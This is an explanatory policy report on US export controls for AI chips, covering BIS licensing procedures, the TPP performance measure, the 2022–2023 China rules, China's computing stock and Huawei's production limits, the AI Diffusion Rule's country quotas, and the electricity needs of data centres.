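# Export Controls, AI Diffusion and Power Supply in US Federal AI Policy

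## How chip controls and electricity supply work

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. The US government uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have the chips, and since October 2022 it has chiefly restricted sales to China. At home, it also tries to find enough electricity for the data centres that American companies want to build. The Department of Energy (DOE) takes part in both efforts. It helps review applications to export chips, owns large sites, lends to energy projects and issues emergency orders to power plants.

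### Who needs an export licence

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls under this Act. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act grants powers to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit their unauthorised export and require licences. These powers also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users inside a foreign country, so a chip remains subject to US controls after its first sale.

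The statute also lets BIS change rules without consulting the public first. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and collect comments, which can take a year or more. BIS can therefore change the terms of the chip trade quickly. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China took effect the day it was published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, a technical description, a reason for control and a set of destinations that require a licence. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips for data centres, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) gives "regional stability" and anti-terrorism as the reasons for both. BIS sorts destinations into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4, which concerns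 missile technology, includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exemptions for some allies. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with US headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarifies that, since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a subsidiary of a Chinese company anywhere in the world.

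For a long time, these requirements applied only to possession of the chips. In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS took the position that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that position, a Chinese company could use rented chips in a third country even if nobody could legally ship those chips to it. The November 2026 rule restricted some of this remote access but did not fully abandon the older position.

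### From application to decision

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant can expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. The 2023 rule also set a presumption of approval for some destinations. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the control list. It did so in January 2026, when it moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still needed a licence.

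*Part 750* of the export regulations sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licence applications. BIS has nine days after it registers an application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and their legal basis. If a department sends no recommendation in that time, BIS treats that department as having no objection.

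Disagreements go up a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS processes and refers the application | 9 days |
| Departments send recommendations | 30 days |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes, by majority | 11 days |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 days |
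| Export Administration Review Board decides | 11 days |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the President | 5 days |

The periods add up to 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve every application or have it referred to the President. But the clock can stop while the applicant supplies more information or negotiates conditions, while US officials check the reliability of a foreign buyer, and while a foreign government provides assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. An application for a large and sensitive chip sale is likely to involve at least one of these, so it can stay open for many months without breaching the limit.

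In the 2018 statute, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress expressed the view that officials should generally decide applications within 30 days. It also prohibited any fee for submitting or considering an application, which bears on the 25 per cent payment the government seeks from H200 sales.

DOE has a secondary role in this procedure. The statute names the Secretary of Energy among the officials the President must rely on to administer export controls, and DOE may review any application. Under the regulations, however, DOE is primarily concerned with goods relevant to nuclear proliferation. Regional stability, the chief basis for the chip controls, is mainly the responsibility of the Defense and State Departments. DOE is interested in chips because its laboratories use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, and BIS justified the 2022 controls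 partly by the role of advanced computing in developing weapons of mass destruction. DOE has no veto, and if it loses the majority vote in the Advisory Committee, the Secretary of Energy must personally sign any further appeal, so the department is unlikely to fight over routine cases.

The process for writing rules is less fixed than the process for granting licences. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule in November 2026, its press notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which ordinarily reviews chip licences.

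### Chips made outside the United States

The United States can control the sale of chips shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer through the foreign direct product rule. Although the chips never enter the United States, the rule applies US export regulations to certain foreign-made goods because they were made using American technology.

The foreign-direct product rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. Under the national security version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item must meet a product test and a country test to be covered, a structure common to the rule's versions. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. The Bureau defines a major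 component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The country test depends on the item's destination. Some versions replace it with a test of what the seller knows about the buyer, as the Bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sets out for companies on certain government blacklists.

Suppose engineers in Europe design an AI chip with American software, and a factory in Taiwan makes it using some American machines. The chip is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090. Either the software or a single essential American machine in the factory can satisfy the product test on its own. If the customer is in China, the seller needs a BIS licence, just as if the chip were shipped from California.

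The country test for advanced chips now covers the whole world. This reach comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule that would have set worldwide licence requirements and country quotas. BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026 but kept this part, as Morrison Foerster note. A chip can therefore be under US jurisdiction on its way to a country for which it needs no licence, which matters if the buyer later wants to resell it.

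Nearly every leading chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule formally covers almost all advanced chips. Enforcement is weaker, because BIS has to learn of a sale between two foreign companies before it can act. The rule also gives Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to build production lines without American tools.

### How regulators measure a chip

The regulations need a number that separates controlled chips from ordinary ones, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the 2023 rule is:

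TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two follows an industry convention that counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets normally apply that convention already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised rate by the bit length.

The measure includes bit length because chips can calculate at several levels of precision. A chip can often calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but less accurately. The effect of a limit on speed alone would therefore depend on which precision the regulator chose. Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length gives the same result, 4,800, for 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. That is the main threshold for control. If a chip's results differ between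 levels of precision, the highest is used.

Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. Its datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard version, but according to a footnote, this assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion. BIS counts only this dense rate, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, half of what the headline figure would give. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on AI computing, uses 15,824. That value comes from the 16-bit rate (989 trillion × 16) and differs only because of rounding.

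| Chip | Dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 8 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 |
| B300 | about 14,000 trillion | 4 | about 56,000 |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits for China. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The B300 figure here is based on that comparison. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

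The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it considerably better at running large models for users. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that memory size and bandwidth are particularly relevant to AI. BIS partly addressed this problem in its January 2026 rule for China, which pairs a TPP ceiling of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. TPP still measures peak arithmetic, and a B300 reaches its full 56,000 only on work that tolerates 4-bit precision.

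### Power, energy and the grid

People often confuse megawatts with megawatt-hours. Megawatts measure power, the rate at which electricity flows, while megawatt-hours measure energy, the quantity that flows over time. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) without interruption for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, roughly what 800,000 American homes use in a year.

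A power system has to provide enough energy over the year and enough power at every moment. It may have ample energy and still lack power for a few hours on a hot afternoon or a freezing morning. Data centres run day and night, so they add to peak demand as well as to the annual total. A centre that could reduce its demand during those few hours would need much less new grid equipment, which is why regulators are interested in flexible customers.

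In much of the country, a grid operator balances electricity supply and demand from second to second. The largest, PJM, serves all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the dense cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. Grid operators do not own the power plants or the lines. They collect offers from plants and call on the cheapest first, then more expensive ones until supply meets demand. They also plan new transmission lines and handle interconnection, which covers the studies, upgrades and agreements that a new plant or large customer needs before it can connect. PJM also holds capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available in a future year, even if they end up running little. In the Southeast and much of the West, utilities run the grid without a regional operator.

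### Who regulates electricity

Since 1935, federal law has divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States regulate the prices final customers pay, local distribution wires and most power plant construction. City and county governments usually decide whether a developer may build a data centre on a given site.

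Texas's main grid lies within the state and has few links to other grids, so most of FERC's authority does not apply there. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of trade reporting, describes the procedure Texas regulators have written for connecting large customers.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has limited control over the electricity system. It cannot set electricity rates or approve an ordinary power plant, but it can order plants to keep running in an emergency, lend money, offer federal land and propose rules to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC is formally part of DOE, but its commissioners decide independently and can reject the Secretary of Energy's proposals.

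A large data centre may fall under both state and federal authority. It is a final customer, which states regulate, but it may connect directly to high-voltage lines that carry power across state borders, which FERC regulates. DOE asked FERC to set national terms for such connections, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, and the request started a dispute over how far federal authority extends. On 18 June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules for large customers appeared inadequate and ordered the operators to respond, according to Utility Dive. Meanwhile, a growing number of states have approved special rates for large customers. A developer may therefore deal with a county, a state commission, a utility, a grid operator and FERC over a single site.

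### How much electricity data centres need

American electricity demand was roughly flat for years before the current wave of data-centre construction, and the power industry had little recent experience with rapid growth. DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 and 4.4 per cent of national consumption. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 per cent of national consumption.

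The 2023 figure is equivalent to constant demand of about 20 gigawatts, and the 2028 range to between 37 and 66 gigawatts. The difference between the low and high ends of that range equals the demand of 29 one-gigawatt sites running continuously. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, gave a more cautious forecast that US data centres would use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is in the lower half of the laboratory's range for 2028. Utility Dive reports that the Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistical agency, has projected that data centres could account for 33 per cent of electricity use in commercial buildings by 2050.

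The forecasters disagree mainly about how many AI chips companies will install, how heavily they will use them and how much extra electricity cooling will take. Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to future demand, because a developer can apply in several places for one project and withdraw later. In Texas the queue of large customers reached 438 gigawatts in 2026, compared with record demand of about 760 gigawatts across the whole contiguous United States as of summer 2025. Meris Lutz, an editor at Utility Dive, says that projected growth in demand is "far outstripping the availability of chips". Most of the Texas queue therefore cannot become working data centres within a few years. DOE's forecast of more frequent blackouts by 2030 is subject to the same uncertainty.

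### From chips to megawatts

The supply of chips limits the demand for power, so it helps to know how much power each chip requires. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's datasheet, but it also needs processors, memory, networking and fans. A complete Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Cooling the building and converting the current might add another 10 per cent, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A one-gigawatt site can therefore run roughly 700,000 H100s.

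This estimate assumes that the whole gigawatt goes to AI servers, that they all run at full load at once, and that the cooling is efficient. If cooling and power conversion added 30 per cent instead of 10, the number of chips would fall to about 600,000. It would fall further if the operator kept power in reserve or ran other equipment on the site. But chips seldom all reach maximum power together, so some operators install more of them.

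Newer chips provide more computing performance per gigawatt. The B300 draws up to 1,100 watts, according to data from Del Sozzo and colleagues. With the same proportional overhead, a gigawatt would support about 450,000 B300s, which is fewer chips than with H100s but 2.25 times the total TPP. A country that could buy only H100-class chips would therefore need about 2.25 gigawatts to match one gigawatt of B300s by this measure. Plentiful electricity can make up for part of a chip restriction, but at a higher cost.

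The conversion also allows a comparison of legal thresholds from the two fields. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies, or others with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, which need roughly one megawatt. DOE's proposed threshold for a large electricity customer is 20 megawatts, enough for about 14,000 H100s. A data centre abroad can therefore be large enough to reach BIS's threshold, while an American one of the same size would be too small to count as a large load under DOE's proposal.

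## The chip controls on China of 2022 and 2023

Before October 2022, BIS mainly restricted computing exports to China by naming particular Chinese organisations, or by holding exporters responsible for what they knew about a buyer's plans. That month, it began to require a licence for any sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to defence work, had made it hard for exporters to tell which goods would end up in weapons.

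### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for the rule. It feared that China would use advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and track its own citizens. It cited, for example, the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build two supercomputers that BIS believed served nuclear weapons work. BIS also noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It said it wanted to limit Chinese AI only for uses contrary to US interests, but the rule also restricted commercial AI because the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military system.

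A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Interconnect speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips spend more of their time waiting.

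Weaker chips needed a licence too if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS also widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations to cover more foreign-made goods.

Restricting finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make their own, so BIS restricted chipmaking equipment as well. It set separate limits for the main kinds of chip:

| Product of the Chinese factory | Licence needed to supply it if it makes |
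|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do the calculating | 16/14-nanometre chips or finer, or any with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18-nanometre memory or finer |
| NAND flash, used for storage | memory with 128 layers or more |

An exporter that knew a factory was over one of these limits needed a licence to supply it with anything under US jurisdiction. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to service the factory's foreign-made equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial in both cases, except for factories in China that belonged to companies from the United States or friendly countries. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine to the controls that October. The proposed MATCH Act would tighten the equipment controls further.

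### From the A800 and H800 to the H20

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could still export a chip that failed one of them. It slowed the interconnects of its A100 and H100 chips to below the limit, kept their arithmetic performance roughly the same, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the gap.

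BIS closed it in October 2023, after concluding that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect limit, so that 4,800 TPP alone was enough to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added limits on performance density, measured as TPP per square millimetre of logic silicon. For chips intended for data centres, the resulting rules were:

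| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

A chip rated at 1,600 TPP would need a licence if its logic silicon covered less than about 270 square millimetres. Gaming chips faced lighter rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that BIS wanted to control weaker data-centre chips without restricting consumer products that buyers could not easily use to train large models.

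The H20, at 2,368 TPP, falls just below the 2,400 threshold. To fall outside the last row of the table as well, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of logic silicon, which is large for the amount of arithmetic it does. Neither rule limited the speed of a chip's own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running trained models for users, although it has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

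The 2023 revision nevertheless made it much harder for China to buy arithmetic throughput. By Zakaria's estimate, China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025, a decision it later partly reversed. Together, those H20s provide less than twice the arithmetic throughput of the 116,000 H800s.

### How much computing power China has

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits AI development at every stage. Developers need chips to run experiments, train the final model and serve it to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* supports this for OpenAI, which in 2025 divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. Officials stressed the military consequences. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the 2023 revision as a way to shut off evasion while keeping a "clear focus on military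 applications", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

If the argument is right, China should have much less computing power than the United States. Analysts measure this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same peak arithmetic. Zakaria counted every route by which Chinese companies obtain chips, using company filings where they exist and simulations where they do not:

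| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented chips in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, against a worldwide stock of about 20 million. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million in 2025. Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work, and also reached 2.8 million. The two did not compare figures until they had finished, though Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

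Other estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, roughly match Zakaria's total for chips inside China, which is 1.8 million without the rented capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's total and so implies roughly 2 million in all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips and puts China's share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and falling. The controls probably explain part of that fall, but American companies' enormous spending on data centres would have reduced China's share anyway.

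The largest item in Zakaria's count is computing power that the 2022 and 2023 rules left available to China. The 2023 revision stopped foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying the chips freely, but CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent them. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, since most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

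### What holds back Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. The gap in computing power is wider because Huawei's chips are much weaker. Huawei's output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

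The number of chips is uncertain. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an internal plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of Huawei's newest chips contains two for computing, so the plan might yield only about 800,000 chips. Epoch's higher figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report on the number of finished chips. If the lower figure is right, Huawei's output would be nearer 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

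Epoch based its estimate on how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. AI chips normally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory dies beside the processor that supply it with data very quickly. Epoch expects about 240,000 of the 2026 chips to use Chinese HBM, another 510,000 to depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the remaining 750,000 to use slower memory that suits only some AI work.

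BIS did not restrict HBM in the 2022 and 2023 rules. By the time it restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. BIS had warned in 2023 that delaying controls gives buyers time to stockpile. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

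Manufacturing is the other constraint. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. It repeats steps on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the yield of SMIC's newer processes at around 20 per cent, meaning that about four in five chips fail. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

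Huawei appears to have redesigned its chips in response. It reduced the area of each computing die from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. In a standard model of random defects, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. A process that produced 20 per cent working dies at the larger size would produce about 38 per cent at the smaller one, though each die would have less computing power.

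The equipment controls have failed to keep SMIC from passing the 16/14-nanometre limit BIS set for logic chips, and the company now mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips. But they have succeeded in keeping SMIC behind TSMC. SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips, and Epoch expects that gap to last through 2030.

### DeepSeek and the gap between models

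The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. According to the online compilation *US vs China*, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier figure is a range, which suggests that it covers several tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The best Chinese models remain some months behind. Public rankings also leave out stronger models that American companies have not released.

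Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models came close to the leading American models around the start of 2025. DeepSeek reported training V3 on only 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to get around the chips' slow interconnect. The critics argue that scarcity taught Chinese developers to do more with less computing power, and that this will make it hard to hold China back by limiting its chips.

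Supporters of the controls draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. The H800 was an American chip that BIS had failed to restrict, so V3 offers evidence of a flaw in the first rule but little about the second. The figure of 2,048 chips also covers only the final training run, not the experiments that preceded it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that more efficient training makes chips more valuable, because developers spend the savings on stronger models.

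DeepSeek's next attempt supports the case for the controls. According to Epoch, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Poor software and reliability contributed to the failure as much as slow chips did, and Huawei may fix these problems as more Chinese developers use its chips.

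Amodei's reply does not fully answer the point about efficiency. If both countries learn to train a given model with a tenth of the chips, the United States keeps its lead at the frontier, but China can still build that model sooner. The controls were meant to prevent specific military uses, some of which may not require the world's best model. The argument from computing power is stronger for serving millions of users or running many AI agents at once, because each additional task needs more chips.

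### Chinese substitutes and lost sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had strengthened Chinese competitors. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress had already passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and would keep the controls as focused as possible.

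The warning has partly come true. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is also expanding and aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, though it faces the same HBM shortage.

But much of this growth has depended on foreign manufacturing. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power in Zakaria's count. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei had evaded the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, which it was using for its 2024 and 2025 chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C also found South Korean memory.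 China was subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the controls did not create its wish for independence, but they did give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

The controls cost Nvidia money, but it is hard to measure how much. As long as buyers elsewhere will take every chip it can make, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it would have sold in China to someone else. Supply does seem tight, and Epoch reports that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because of shortages and rising prices. The longer-term risk is to Nvidia's software. The company has improved its products for years by working with the most demanding AI developers, and Chinese developers may now help Huawei in the same way. Epoch considers this possible but at an early stage, and says that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

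### Whether cheap electricity can replace better chips

Some argue that China can make up for inefficient chips with its plentiful electricity. In a letter to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. If American data centres have to wait for power and Chinese ones do not, the American lead in chips could matter less than it appears.

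Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. By Zakaria's conversion, each chip equals 0.77 of an H100. Adding 10 per cent for cooling and power conversion gives about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against 1.4 for the H100 and 0.63 for Nvidia's newer B300. Huawei's system therefore uses more than three times as much electricity as the B300 for the same peak arithmetic. OpenAI's chips averaged about 1.1 kilowatts in 2025, by Epoch's figures.

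China can easily supply the power that Huawei's AI chips need. At 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, Huawei's likely 2026 output would need about 1.9 gigawatts, less than half a per cent of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. Power does not limit Chinese AI, even allowing for wind and solar plants running only part of the time.

The supply of chips limits China's computing power, and more electricity does not produce more chips. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make about 26 times as much computing power as Epoch expects it to make that year. Running that many Huawei chips would take roughly 48 gigawatts, which China might be able to supply. Nvidia's output would need about 14 gigawatts at the B300's efficiency, spread across its customers around the world. Power shortages would have to leave more than 95 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 chips idle for Huawei's expected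 output that year to match the computing power of those still running.

Electricity could matter more by 2030. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At today's efficiency, these chips would need 25 to 38 gigawatts, so a country that could connect them quickly would have an advantage. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell, which would let American data centres do more with the power they already have.

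## The AI Diffusion Rule and controls on model weights

The 2022 and 2023 controls left most of the world free to buy AI chips in any quantity, and Chinese companies could rent those chips or obtain them through intermediaries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. It also required an export licence for some trained AI models, which no US rule had done before. BIS never enforced the main requirements, and in November 2026 it removed most of them.

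### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful class of AI chips to any country. The bureau would treat a buyer according to the chips' destination and where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Allied | The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; in the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland | No licence, if the buyer signed a certificate |
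| Middle | All countries outside the other two groups, such as Poland, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licence, with approval presumed up to a national quota |
| Embargoed | China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence, with denial presumed, as before |

BIS chose the allied countries because it judged that they guarded against diversion and that their companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. An Indian company's data centre in Germany could not use the exemption, because its parent company was based outside the listed countries.

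In the certificate, an allied buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies outside the group or to rent those companies enough capacity to train a model the rule controlled. Sellers had to send the certificate to BIS once a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

BIS made a separate exception for private companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, so that hardware could pass through foreign factories without using up a country's quota. Those companies could not use the chips to train models.

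### The quota for one country

Each country in the middle group could have up to 790 million TPP of licensed chips installed between 2025 and the end of 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100s, which would need roughly 70 megawatts of power.

If BIS had licensed one Polish company to buy 30,000 H100s, the order would have used 475 million TPP of Poland's quota and left 315 million. A second company that applied for 25,000 could have expected approval for only about 19,900. Once a country reached its quota, BIS would refuse further applications, although chips that failed or left the country would free up room.

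BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), so each newer chip used up more of it. Poland could have bought about 14,100 of Nvidia's B300s, which would have needed about 31 megawatts. Buying them instead of older chips would have saved electricity without increasing the total computing performance Poland was allowed.

Without a licence, a buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national quota, so these orders did not use it up. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum could therefore have brought in more chips in one year than the quota allowed in three. However, BIS required certificates from the buyers and barred sales through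 distributors, which would have made such a scheme easier to spot.

A government could also get its country's quota doubled by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. The regulations' list of countries that had done so was still empty in late July 2025, in the copy reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). By then, BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

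### Authorised data-centre operators

The national quota applied only to buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. A data-centre operator could instead apply for authorisation, and its chips would then count against its own limit. Applicants had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for unclassified cloud services (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

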